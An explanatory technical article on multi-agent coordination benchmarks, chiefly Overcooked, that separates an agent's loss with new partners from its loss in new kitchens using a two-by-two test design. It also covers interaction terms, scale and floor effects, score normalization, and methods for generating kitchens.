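# Separating partner generalization from environment generalization in coordination benchmarks

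## What a new partner and a new environment each demand of a cooperating agent

A coordination benchmark measures how well an artificial agent works with a partner on a shared task. Most of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks work in the same kitchen for a joint score. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Almost all of them vary the partner but not the kitchen.

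A common kind of failure is hard to interpret when the partner and the environment change together. Suppose an agent has learned to make soup in one kitchen with a copy of itself, and the pair does it well. An experimenter then pairs the agent with a stranger, moves the onions and the pot, and watches the agent stand in a corner for the rest of the game. The agent may be waiting for a plate that its copy always brought but the stranger doesn't. Or it may have learned only a route through the old kitchen, and would have got stuck in the new one with any partner, including its copy. The score is zero in both cases, but more varied training partners would help with the first problem and more varied training kitchens with the second. To choose between these remedies, the experimenter needs to test the agent with the stranger in the old kitchen and with its copy in the new one.

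### How Overcooked works

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the version of the game that later work adopted. On every timestep, each cook in a grid kitchen takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for it to cook, tip the soup into a dish and carry the dish to the serving area. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Other experiments use different lengths (Zhang and colleagues gave human players 200 timesteps), which alone makes raw scores hard to compare across papers.

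The game has five original layouts, which most later studies reuse. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to load onions and the other to deliver soup, and a good team divides the work accordingly. In Coordination Ring, both cooks must travel between opposite corners of the kitchen, and they block each other if they go round in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone, so they need a joint plan. In Counter Circuit, cooks can carry onions the long way round or pass them across the middle counter, a shortcut that players tend not to see at first.

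### One score, three arguments

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, define the team's score as a function of the two players and the task. With the agent under test written first, it is

$$S(\pi, \rho, m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

The first argument, $\pi$, is the policy of the agent under test, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The second, $\rho$, is the partner's policy. The partner can be a copy of the agent, an agent from another training run, a hand-written program, a person, or a model that imitates recorded human play. The third, $m$, is the environment, which sets the walls, the positions of the pots and dispensers, and where the cooks stand at the start of the game. The rules of cooking and the reward $R$ stay the same across environments. On the right-hand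 side, $s_t$ is the state of the kitchen at timestep $t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' actions, and $H$ is the length of the game. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the starting state and in the players' choices.

$S$ describes the team as a whole, so a low value does not show which of the three arguments is responsible. It is also easy to change two of them at once by accident. Carroll and colleagues repeated their tests with the cooks' starting positions swapped, and the swap mattered most in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where cooks on the two sides of the kitchen do different jobs. Starting positions are part of $m$, so an experimenter who brings in a new partner and also moves the agent to the other side has changed the environment as well.

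### Why separately trained agents clash

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, so a self-play score is $S(\pi, \pi, m)$. The method produced superhuman players of Go and chess, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent. When players share a reward, an unexpected move by one hurts both, as Carroll and colleagues point out, even if the move isn't a mistake.

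*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Agents that train together settle on a lever and score 1 every time, while strangers can only guess, for an expected score of 0.1. If matching on one of the levers is worth 0.9 instead, self-play still settles on one of the other nine, because that scores best with a copy of the agent. Strangers who each pick one of those nine can expect about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so two strangers who both look for a choice that needs no prior agreement will pick it and earn 0.9.

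The choice among the nine equal levers is a convention. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) follow the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. They contrast conventions with behavior that the task's rules enforce, which any competent partner would show. In Overcooked, putting three onions in the pot is a rule, and walking clockwise around the ring is a convention. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents followed such a convention in Coordination Ring, usually expecting traffic in only one direction for any given part of the job. Human players had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way.

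Cross-play is the standard test of partner generalization. The experimenter runs the same training algorithm from different random seeds, then measures $S(\pi, \pi', m)$ with $\pi$ and $\pi'$ taken from different runs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses a harder version, held-out cross-play, in which the partner comes from a different training method.

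The wider problem has two overlapping names, zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination as a question for designers who build agents independently and cannot agree on strategies beforehand: what learning procedure should they all use so that their agents cooperate at the first meeting? The partner is therefore another agent built with the same aim. Ad hoc teamwork is older and makes fewer assumptions about the partner. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) asked for an agent that can work usefully with teammates it has never met, whatever they do, including old systems that nobody can reprogram. Research on ad hoc teamwork often lets the agent learn about its teammates as they play, while strict zero-shot coordination leaves no time for that. Usage has since loosened. Jha and colleagues say "zero-shot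 coordination" when the partner is a new run of the same algorithm and "ad hoc teamplay" when it comes from a different algorithm or is human. In its broad sense, zero-shot coordination covers any first meeting with an independently trained partner, without further training.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. An evaluator repeatedly draws a task at random, draws a competent team, removes one member, and puts each candidate in the empty place in turn, adding the resulting score to that candidate's total. Unlike most Overcooked studies, this procedure varies partners and tasks together. But because it sums all the scores, the totals can rank the candidates but don't show whether the loser struggled with its teammates or with the tasks.

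### Three ways to train the agent

Self-play in one layout is the simplest regime. The agent plays both cooks in a single kitchen $m_0$, and training raises $S(\pi, \pi, m_0)$. Because the agent never trains with another partner or in another kitchen, it can come to rely on one convention and on movements that only make sense on that grid, such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact" (an example from Jha and colleagues).

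Population-based training in one layout keeps the kitchen and replaces the copy with a pool of partners, so that training raises the average of $S(\pi, \rho, m_0)$ over the pool. The usual baseline is fictitious co-play (FCP), from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first train 32 agents in self-play from different random seeds and save three snapshots of each: untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. The seeds supply different conventions and the snapshots different levels of skill. They then freeze the pool and train a new agent to score as well as it can with all of these partners. Frozen partners cannot adapt, so the new agent has to. (Carroll and colleagues use the name "population-based training" for an earlier algorithm in which the whole population learns together. Strouse and colleagues argue that populations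 of that kind drift toward playing alike, which defeats the purpose.)

The other common single-layout baseline, E3T, gets varied partners without a pool. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, pair the agent with a blend of itself and a random player:

$$\rho = \epsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}} + (1 - \epsilon)\,\pi$$

A larger $\epsilon$ makes the partner both less predictable and less competent. A second component of the agent predicts the partner's next action from its recent ones, and the agent uses this prediction to choose its own action. The approach is attractive because it takes less computing time. Yan and colleagues report that one pool-based method needed over 15 hours on a single graphics card for each layout, while plain self-play needed less than an hour. Training pool-based agents for a hundred kitchens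 would mean repeating that process a hundred times.

Cross-environment training varies the kitchen instead. Jha and colleagues use a program to generate a very large number of solvable kitchens and train one agent in self-play across them to raise the average of $S(\pi, \pi, m)$ over $m$. They hold out the five original layouts for testing. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment in 2019, guessing that an agent forced to work in arbitrary layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to the ones people use. Zhang and colleagues vary the partner as well. They train a pool of self-play agents across generated kitchens, freeze it, and then train a new agent with that pool, again across kitchens. Their objective averages $S(\pi, \rho, m)$ over both $\rho$ and $m$.

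Training regimes compared in this way often differ in the amount of training too. Jha and colleagues gave every method 3 billion timesteps, but Kang and colleagues followed each method's published settings, which meant 3 billion for cross-environment training and 30 million for FCP and E3T. In the second comparison, the cross-environment agents therefore had a hundred times as much experience, as well as a different kind.

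### Why the two demands are linked

The partner and the environment are separate in the formula, and an experimenter can vary them separately, but the effect of changing one depends on the other. The basic reason, according to Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, is that the coordination a team needs depends on the kitchen's structure, such as narrow passages or a lopsided division of work.

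A small grid game from Jha and colleagues illustrates this dependence. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid, earn a reward when they stand on different green squares, and lose a point for each step. When both squares are equally far from both players, there are two equally good plans (red goes up and blue down, or the reverse), and players who haven't trained together may well choose incompatible ones. If the squares are moved so that each is nearer to a different player, only one plan is best, and the players no longer need a convention even though the partner is the same. Adding destinations increases the number of possible conventions. Kang and colleagues tested four agents that must reach four different goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

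The Overcooked layouts differ in the same way. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents for each layout and tested every pairing:

| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 |
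| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 |

The training method and the kind of partner are the same in every row. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents lose more than half their score with partners they didn't train with, but a researcher who tested only the first two layouts would conclude that they coordinate well with such partners. Gessler and colleagues think the first two layouts offer few high-scoring strategies, so separate training runs produce agents that play much alike.

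That reading is also a reason to be suspicious of the zero. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues found that their self-play agents used only the top pot, while humans used both. The agent would stand waiting for someone to deliver the soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. These were different agents from the ones in the table, so the habit may not carry over. But Jha and colleagues warn that if every run happens to learn the same convention, cross-play scores will be high and the agents will still fail with anyone who follows a different one.

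The top-pot agent also shows that an agent's experience of its environment depends on its partner. Its training kitchen had a bottom pot, but the copy it trained with never used that pot, so the agent had almost no experience of soup cooking there. Gessler and colleagues noticed something similar when they played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. In Cramped Room, the simplest layout, a human who left plates on several counters could bring the agent to a halt. It would stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, although it could perform every step that the next soup required. The map was the one it had trained on, but the new partner had put the kitchen into an unfamiliar state. A test that changes only the partner will count the resulting loss as a partner problem.

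Training on many kitchens widens the range of states an agent meets, but it does not make every run settle on the same habits. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had each trained across generated kitchens and tested them in Counter Circuit, a kitchen none of them had trained in. They put each agent in the same situation, holding an onion and facing left, directly below the right-hand pot. Some agents tended to keep walking left, while others went up to the pot and used it. A partner who expects one of these behaviors and gets the other faces the lever problem again.

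## Setting out the four test conditions and measuring the gaps

Because the effect of a partner can depend on the kitchen, testing an agent with a stranger in its old kitchen and with its usual partner in a new one doesn't predict what will happen when both change at once. An experimenter also needs to test that combination, and needs a baseline in which neither has changed. As long as the agent under test stays the same, the score depends only on the partner and the environment, so the notation shortens to $S(\text{partner}, \text{environment})$. With "old" for familiar and "new" for novel, the four conditions are:

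| | Familiar environment | Novel environment |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | $S(\text{old}, \text{old})$ | $S(\text{old}, \text{new})$ |
| Novel partner | $S(\text{new}, \text{old})$ | $S(\text{new}, \text{new})$ |

Each entry is normally an average over several partners and environments, and the averages are comparable only if both rows use the same kitchens and both columns use the same partners. An experimenter who tests an agent with its copy in five new kitchens, but with strangers in only the easiest two, will underestimate how much the agent's score drops with strangers. Game length and starting positions should also match, and the strangers need to be able to cook in the new kitchens.

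### Which partners count as familiar

A partner is familiar if the agent met it in training, so the same partner can be familiar to one agent and novel to another. A self-play agent trains only with a copy of itself, so its score with that copy belongs in the top row of the table, for familiar partners. Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains an agent with a pool of frozen partners but never with a copy of itself, so the agent's score with its copy belongs in the bottom row, for novel partners.

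In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained agents in groups, with each agent filling exactly one player slot, and then tested copies of a single agent in all the slots. In a game where players carry molecules around to keep two reaction cycles running, one type of agent did well with its own group and with outsiders but badly with copies of itself. Some members of the group had specialized, and they relied on the others to behave in ways that their copies didn't.

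A pool also makes the baseline harder to interpret. A third of the partners in an FCP pool are untrained, which lowers $S(\text{old}, \text{old})$. A competent stranger may then do better than the average familiar partner, producing a negative partner gap. That gap would mostly reflect the stranger's cooking skill, not whether the agent copes with unfamiliar conventions. Comparing only the fully trained members of the pool with fully trained strangers largely avoids this problem.

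Whether an environment counts as new also depends on the agent's training. Counter Circuit is familiar to an FCP agent that trained there, but new to a cross-environment agent whose designers held it out of training. Testing both agents with strangers in Counter Circuit therefore compares one agent's $S(\text{new}, \text{old})$ with the other's $S(\text{new}, \text{new})$. This comparison is useful because if the cross-environment agent won, it would win despite a disadvantage, but the difference between the two scores is neither a partner gap nor an environment gap.

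### The partner gap, the environment gap and the interaction

The partner gap $P$ is the score lost when only the partner changes, and the environment gap $E$ is the score lost when only the environment changes:

$$P = S(\text{old}, \text{old}) - S(\text{new}, \text{old})$$

$$E = S(\text{old}, \text{old}) - S(\text{old}, \text{new})$$

Both gaps start from the baseline, so neither uses the score with both changes. The interaction $I$ brings it in, by comparing what the new partner costs in the old environment with what the same partner costs in the new one:

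$$I = P - \left[S(\text{old}, \text{new}) - S(\text{new}, \text{new})\right]$$

$$I = S(\text{old}, \text{old}) - S(\text{new}, \text{old}) - S(\text{old}, \text{new}) + S(\text{new}, \text{new})$$

Comparing what the new environment costs with each partner gives the same expression. To get the total loss, add the two gaps and subtract the interaction. The sum $P + E$ contains $S(\text{old}, \text{old})$ twice, and subtracting $I$ removes one of these along with both of the single-change scores:

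$$P + E - I = S(\text{old}, \text{old}) - S(\text{new}, \text{new})$$

Here is an illustrative example, with invented scores:

| | Familiar environment | Novel environment | Lost to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Novel partner | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Lost to the partner | 80 | 20 | |

The partner gap is 80 and the environment gap is 160. They sum to 240, which is more than the team could lose. The actual loss is 180, and the interaction accounts for the difference of 60.

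The partner's share of the 180-point drop depends on whether the experimenter changes the partner or the kitchen first. If the partner changes first, the score falls from 200 to 120, so the partner's share is 80. If the kitchen changes first, the score falls to 40, and the new partner then lowers it to 20, so the partner's share is only 20. Both orders end at the same score, and the data give no reason to prefer either one. The Shapley value from game theory averages them, which gives 50 points to the partner and 130 to the kitchen. But this splits the interaction equally by convention, and the four scores are more informative than any such split.

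A positive interaction means that the two losses overlap. An agent stuck in the corner of a new kitchen won't bring many onions to any partner, so it matters less who the partner is. A negative interaction means that making both changes together lowers the score by more than the sum of the separate losses. Suppose the scores were 200 at baseline, 180 with a new partner, 170 in a new kitchen and 60 with both. The separate losses are 20 and 30, so someone who ran just the single-change tests might expect to lose about 50 points with both changes, but the actual loss is 140.

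The grid game from Jha and colleagues suggests how this could happen. An agent might train only on layouts where each of the two green squares is nearer to a different player, so that one plan is clearly best. A competent stranger would follow the same plan. If the squares are then moved to equal distances, the agent may still do well with a copy of itself, if the two happen to break the tie in compatible ways. Only testing it with a stranger in the new layout would reveal that it has no good way to break the tie with anyone else.

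### Points, proportions and pass rates

The size of an interaction, and even its sign, depends on the scale. In the illustrative table, the new partner lowers the score by 80 points in the old kitchen and by only 20 in the new one. As a proportion, the drop is almost the same in both kitchens and slightly larger in the new one, where the score falls to 20/40 = 0.5 of its value with the old partner, compared with 120/200 = 0.6 in the old kitchen.

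Medical researchers face the same choice when they test two treatments in one trial. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out an additive interaction, which has the same form as $I$, and one for ratios. Applied to the cooking scores, the ratio version is

$$\frac{S(\text{new}, \text{new}) \times S(\text{old}, \text{old})}{S(\text{new}, \text{old}) \times S(\text{old}, \text{new})} = \frac{20 \times 200}{120 \times 40} \approx 0.83$$

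where 1 means no interaction. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, discuss the problem in psychology and call an interaction "removable" if it can appear or disappear with the choice of scale. They warn about yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or a ceiling, and coordination benchmarks have both.

For example, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report both the average score and a "solved rate", the share of games in which the team delivers at least two soups. At 20 points a soup, the team in the illustrative table delivers ten soups at baseline, six with the new partner, two in the new kitchen and one with both changes. If every game matched the average for its condition, the solved rates would be 1, 1, 1 and 0. Both gaps would then be zero and the interaction would be −1, as if the agent struggled only when the partner and kitchen were both new. Measured in points, the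 same games give an interaction of +60.

Some interactions do survive a change of scale. If a new partner lowers the score in the old kitchen and raises it in the new one, no rescaling that keeps better scores above worse ones can remove the reversal. For the rest, the right scale depends on the question. Someone who needs soup should count soups, while someone who wants to know whether an agent loses the same share of its productivity to strangers everywhere should use proportions. It's best to choose before seeing the results, and to publish all four raw scores so that readers can check the other scale. (Proportions also need a meaningful zero, so they don't work for games where scores can be negative.)

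### Floor effects

A team that scores 40 with a familiar partner can lose at most 40 points to a new one, unless the game has penalties. In the illustrative example, this limit accounts for most of the interaction. The total loss can't exceed the baseline score of 200, and the two gaps add up to 240, so the interaction has to be at least 40 whatever happens in the fourth condition. Only the remaining 20 points depended on running the test. In general, if the lowest possible score is zero,

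$$I \geq P + E - S(\text{old}, \text{old})$$

Proportions don't solve the problem, because they become very unstable when scores are near the floor. If the team with the new partner delivered one more soup per game in the new kitchen, the share of its score that it kept would jump from 0.5 to 1.

There can be no partner gap when agents score at the floor. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent acting at random will probably have a gap of zero between training and testing. They recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, to break ties between methods or when assurance about performance matters more than the average. Leibo and colleagues tested agents in a cooking game modeled on Overcooked, and none scored above random even in training. A small difference between familiar and unfamiliar partners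 in that game would therefore not be evidence that the agents cooperated well.

The floor isn't always zero, either. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), an agent that chose its actions at random got the best score in one type of cooking test. The other players were competent and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. So when one cook can run the kitchen alone, a decent team score may be entirely the partner's work. A better floor is the score that the same partner gets with a random or idle teammate in the same kitchen, which takes little extra work to measure.

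Scores can also bunch at the top. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven training methods, which scored nearly the same on two of the usual layouts, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where plain self-play already did well. The differences grew on layouts that required more frequent interaction or added more recipes. Testing whether a new environment makes unfamiliar partners harder to work with therefore needs a baseline where the team's score is high enough to fall and an unfamiliar partner can lower it.

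### Comparing kitchens with different maximum scores

Some kitchens yield less soup than others, even for agents trained in them. Gessler and colleagues trained separate self-play specialists for each layout, and these scored 278 with their copies in Asymmetric Advantages and 163 in Counter Circuit. An agent that trained in Asymmetric Advantages and matched both scores would have an environment gap of 115 points, even though it played the unfamiliar kitchen as well as agents that trained there. The experimenter therefore has to put the scores on a common scale before averaging across kitchens or comparing their gaps.

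One method comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 single-player video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They rescale each game's raw score $R$ using constants that roughly mark its lowest and highest values:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The result is only as reliable as the constants used to calculate it. Leibo and colleagues estimated the lower limit with random agents and the upper limit with "exploiters", which trained directly on each test. They set the worst agent's score to 0 and the best agent's to 1. Agapiou and colleagues used the same procedure and describe several ways it gave misleading results. In the game Coins, the random agent scored so far below zero that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In some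 other tests, including several in the cooking game, the exploiter did no better than the random agent.

Wang and colleagues adjust for the partner instead. For each test partner, they train an approximate best response, an agent optimized to score as well as possible with that partner. They then divide the tested agent's score by the best response's score with the same partner. With a slow or clumsy partner, a team score of 120 may be nearly the best possible, in which case the agent's ratio is close to 1. The methods they tested fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with mediocre ones. Average points can hide this, because an agent can earn more points with an expert even when it falls further short of the best response.

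The same calculation extends to environments if the experimenter trains a best response for every pair of partner and kitchen, but this takes a lot of compute and can mislead in the familiar-partner row. When a self-play agent plays badly in a new kitchen, so does its copy, and even the best response to that copy may score very little. Dividing by this low score could make the agent look fine and hide the environment gap. To measure that gap, it is better to divide by a competent team's score in that kitchen, such as the self-play score of specialists trained there. Dividing by the best response suits comparisons between partners within one kitchen. Whatever the denominator, the interaction has to be recalculated on the new scale.

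### Benchmarks that vary one factor

The Melting Pot suite tests whether agents can deal with unfamiliar players in a familiar setting. It separates a game's physical setting, which includes the map, objects and rules, from a "background population" of other players. Researchers can train their agents in the physical setting as much as they like, but the agents never meet the background population until the test. The 2021 version (Leibo et al.) had more than 80 tests, and the 2022 version (Agapiou et al.) had more than 250, in over 50 physical settings.

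In one of the games, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colors, and the berries ripen faster if everyone plants the same color. One test puts four agents that prefer red berries among twelve players who plant green, so the agents do best by planting green too. Another test uses the same field and the same four positions, but the twelve other players plant red. Because only the other players change, a difference between the two scores must come from them.

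Varying the players was practical because more training runs can produce new ones with little effort, whereas Leibo and colleagues compare building a new test environment to designing a new computer game. Their design also produced clear partner gaps. In a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperating can earn a high reward but is risky if others don't, some agents trained to maximize the group's reward did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. These group-reward agents' scores fell closer to random with unfamiliar players. They had met only cooperators in training, so players who didn't cooperate could exploit them.

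Melting Pot therefore covers the familiar-environment column of the table. It doesn't test whether an agent that can handle unfamiliar partners in an environment it knows could also do so in a new one. Moving the agent from one Melting Pot game to another wouldn't settle this, because the games can differ in what an agent sees and which actions it can take.

Procgen has the opposite design. A program generates the levels of each game, and Cobbe and colleagues train an agent on 500 of them and test it on levels it hasn't seen. Most of their agents did much worse on the new levels, and closing the gap sometimes took as many as 10,000 training levels. In some games the gap was small only because the agents did poorly on both sets, which is another floor effect. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. These agents seemed to make good progress, but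 testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen has no partners, but researchers can apply its design to a cooperative game by testing self-play agents in new kitchens, which provides the familiar-partner row. Each agent plays with a copy of itself that has the same habits in every kitchen, so the agent could score high in this row and still fail completely with any other partner.

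Ruhdorfer and colleagues go further in their Overcooked benchmark. They train agents on generated kitchens and test them on the five original layouts, which the agents haven't seen, first with copies of themselves and then with unfamiliar partners. This gives both scores in the novel-environment column, and the difference between them is how much the score drops with a new partner in a new kitchen. But the protocol doesn't test new partners in the training kitchens, so it can't show whether the same partners would cause a different drop there. If the agents also score near the minimum in the new kitchens, even a large weakness with unfamiliar partners may not show up in the difference.

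### A foraging experiment with all four conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran the full two-by-two test in a small foraging game adapted from cooperation tasks in neuroscience. Two agents move around a grid that contains two goals, and they earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The environments differ in the positions of the goals, which a program places at random. Zhang and colleagues kept one set of positions and some of the partners for testing.

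The four training methods they compared also form a two-by-two design. Self-play varied neither the partner nor the goals. FCP varied only the partner. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), Jha and colleagues' method, varied only the goals and trained each agent with a copy of itself. Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), Zhang and colleagues' own method, varied both. Its training pool consisted of snapshots of six self-play agents from early, middle and late in their training. Two more agents served as test partners.

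All four methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goals. When the goals moved, the self-play and FCP agents failed. CEC agents handled the new goals well, but their scores dropped with new partners. Only CECP agents coped with both changes together, scoring about twice as much as CEC agents in that condition.

For self-play and FCP, the environment gap takes up most of the baseline score. If the agents are close to zero once the goals have moved, a new partner can't lower the score much further, so the interaction is forced to be nearly as large as the partner gap. Their failure with both changes is therefore no evidence about how they handle strangers. Only the test with a new partner at the old goals can provide that. FCP's result is the more informative of the two, because its agents had trained with many partners and still failed when the goals moved. Practice with different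 partners did not teach them to find a goal in a different place. (Their familiar partners may have been lost as well, and one lost player is enough to cost both the reward.)

CEC shows the reverse pattern. Its environment gap is small, so nearly all of the loss when both the partner and the environment change comes from the new partner. CEC would have appeared successful if it had been tested only with familiar partners. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied environments alone did not stop these agents from forming conventions.

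Chance may explain why CEC agents score about half as much as CECP agents. There are two goals, so two strangers who each pick one at random will choose the same one half the time, as in the lever game with only two levers. If CECP agents nearly always meet, CEC agents score about as well as if they were guessing. But this match could be a coincidence, because a player that sees its partner heading for the other goal may still have time to change course.

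Zhang and colleagues also paired every CEC agent with every other CEC agent at the held-out goals, and did the same for CECP. The difference between an agent's score with its copy and its score with the others was smaller for CECP, which they take as a sign that CECP is more robust to new partners. For CEC, this difference is exactly the drop in score caused by a new partner in a new environment. For CECP, it measures something slightly different, because a CECP agent trains with a frozen pool and never with its copy, so both scores are with partners it didn't train with. A small difference still shows that separately trained CECP agents coordinate about as well as identical ones, but the proper measure of the partner gap is the difference between an agent's scores with the pool and with the held-out partners.

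It's less clear why CECP did better than CEC. Besides using varied partners, CECP trains the agent to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and the action it is about to take. Good predictions depend on anticipating the partner, so this objective alone could help the agent play with strangers. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's group had already tried to combine varied partners with varied environments using standard models, without good results. Removing the prediction objective from CECP also lowered its cross-play scores, so at least some of its advantage probably comes from prediction.

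## Building environments the agent has not seen

In the foraging experiment, new environments differed only in where the two goals were on the same open grid. A kitchen has more parts to change. The mildest change is to move the pots, dispensers and serving area to other tiles along the same counters. Changing the walls can open or close routes, and enlarging the kitchen makes every trip longer.

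Changing the recipe or the rules is a different test from changing the layout. *CooT* (2025) includes a version of Coordination Ring with tomatoes as well as onions, which allows five soups instead of one. An agent trained only with onions has never learned how to use a tomato, so its failure there wouldn't show that it had memorized a layout. In CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*, a software version of the layouts from Gessler and colleagues, only one cook can see each game's recipe. The other has to work it out from what its partner does or signals. This rule changes the task and also makes the agent more dependent on its partner, so it would make the partner and environment generalization gaps harder to separate. An experimenter interested in layouts should keep the recipe and rules fixed, and ideally change object positions, walls and size in separate tests.

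### Making kitchens and checking that they work

The simplest generators place everything at random and discard the kitchens that fail a check. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) uses one to produce long series of kitchens for agents that learn them one after another. The generator picks a random height and width, builds the outer wall, and puts one or two of each station on random tiles. It then adds inner walls until a set share of the tiles is blocked, and places the cooks. The easiest kitchens are 6 or 7 tiles on a side with about 15% of the inside blocked, and the hardest are 10 or 11 tiles on a side with about 35% blocked.

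A validator then searches outward from each cook's starting tile to find everything the cook can walk to. Together, the cooks must be able to reach every kind of station, and each must have something useful to do. If one cook can't reach every kind of station alone, the two must share a counter where they can pass things across. The check takes very little computing time. In kitchens at least 8 tiles on a side with no more than 15% blocked, fewer than 1% of attempts fail it.

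However, the search treats the other cook's tile as open floor. Two cooks can't get past each other in a corridor one tile wide, so a kitchen can pass the check and still leave one of them cut off from the pot. The check also ignores the time limit, and a kitchen is useless as a test if the first soup takes longer than the game lasts. A recorded game in which some team delivers a soup is better evidence that the kitchen is usable.

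Newer tools make it easy to build elaborate kitchens, but these need the same checks. *DuoCook* (2026) used coding agents to build kitchens in a video game engine from reference layouts. Researchers then corrected the kitchens by hand and ran a script to confirm that the required objects and characters were present and correctly named. The script alone wouldn't establish that a team can cook there, because a required object could be out of reach.

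### Many arrangements of five floor plans

Jha and colleagues start from kitchens that already work. Their generator builds each training kitchen as follows:

1. It picks one of the five original layouts at random, each with equal probability, and removes the objects and cooks, leaving only walls and floor.
2. It places one onion pile, one plate pile, one pot and one serving area on wall tiles that a cook can reach.
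3. It adds a second copy of each object on the remaining wall tiles.
4. It places the cooks on free floor tiles. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where a divider splits the kitchen, it puts one cook on each side.
5. It rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees.
6. It surrounds the kitchen with extra wall tiles until the grid measures 9 by 9, because the agent's neural network needs an input of fixed size.
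7. It compares the positions of the serving areas, pots, plate piles and onion piles with those in the held-out test kitchens. If they are all the same, it starts again.

The description and the pseudocode differ on the third step. The description allows the second copies on any unoccupied wall tile, including tiles no cook can reach, while the pseudocode allows only reachable ones. This affects whether agents train with objects in view that they can't reach, so anyone rebuilding the generator would need to check the released code.

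Steps 2 and 4 replace a solvability check and should nearly always be enough, but the rules seem to allow a few unsolvable kitchens. In Forced Coordination, for example, onions and plates could fill the whole counter between the two halves, with both pots on one side and both serving areas on the other. The cooks then couldn't get a finished soup across. A search like the one in *MEAL* would catch these kitchens if it also required a free tile on the shared counter.

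Jha and colleagues report up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible kitchens but do not show the calculation. At 400 timesteps per game, their 3 billion timesteps of training amount to 7.5 million games, so an agent trains on fewer than one in ten billion of these kitchens. It almost certainly never trains on an exact copy of a test kitchen, so the final step rejects very little.

The test kitchens closely resemble the training ones. All five have wall plans that the agent sees throughout training, each in about a fifth of its games. Only the exact arrangement of objects is new. A kitchen that differed from Counter Circuit only in having one onion pile moved by a single tile would pass the final check. Counter Circuit turned on its side would apparently pass too, unless the held-out list includes rotated copies. The 100 generated kitchens that Jha and colleagues also use for testing come from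 the same five plans. Good scores on either set therefore show that an agent can cope with new arrangements of objects within walls it knows, but not that it can cope with new walls.

### Letting a designer place everything

In the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, from Ruhdorfer and colleagues, a designer fills an empty grid one item at a time. The designer can be a trained neural network or a random process. It places between one and 15 walls, the two cooks, and one or two of each kind of station. Training never uses the five original layouts. The generator doesn't guarantee that a kitchen can be solved. Ruhdorfer and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the random kitchens can't be, and many others need long, inefficient sequences of actions.

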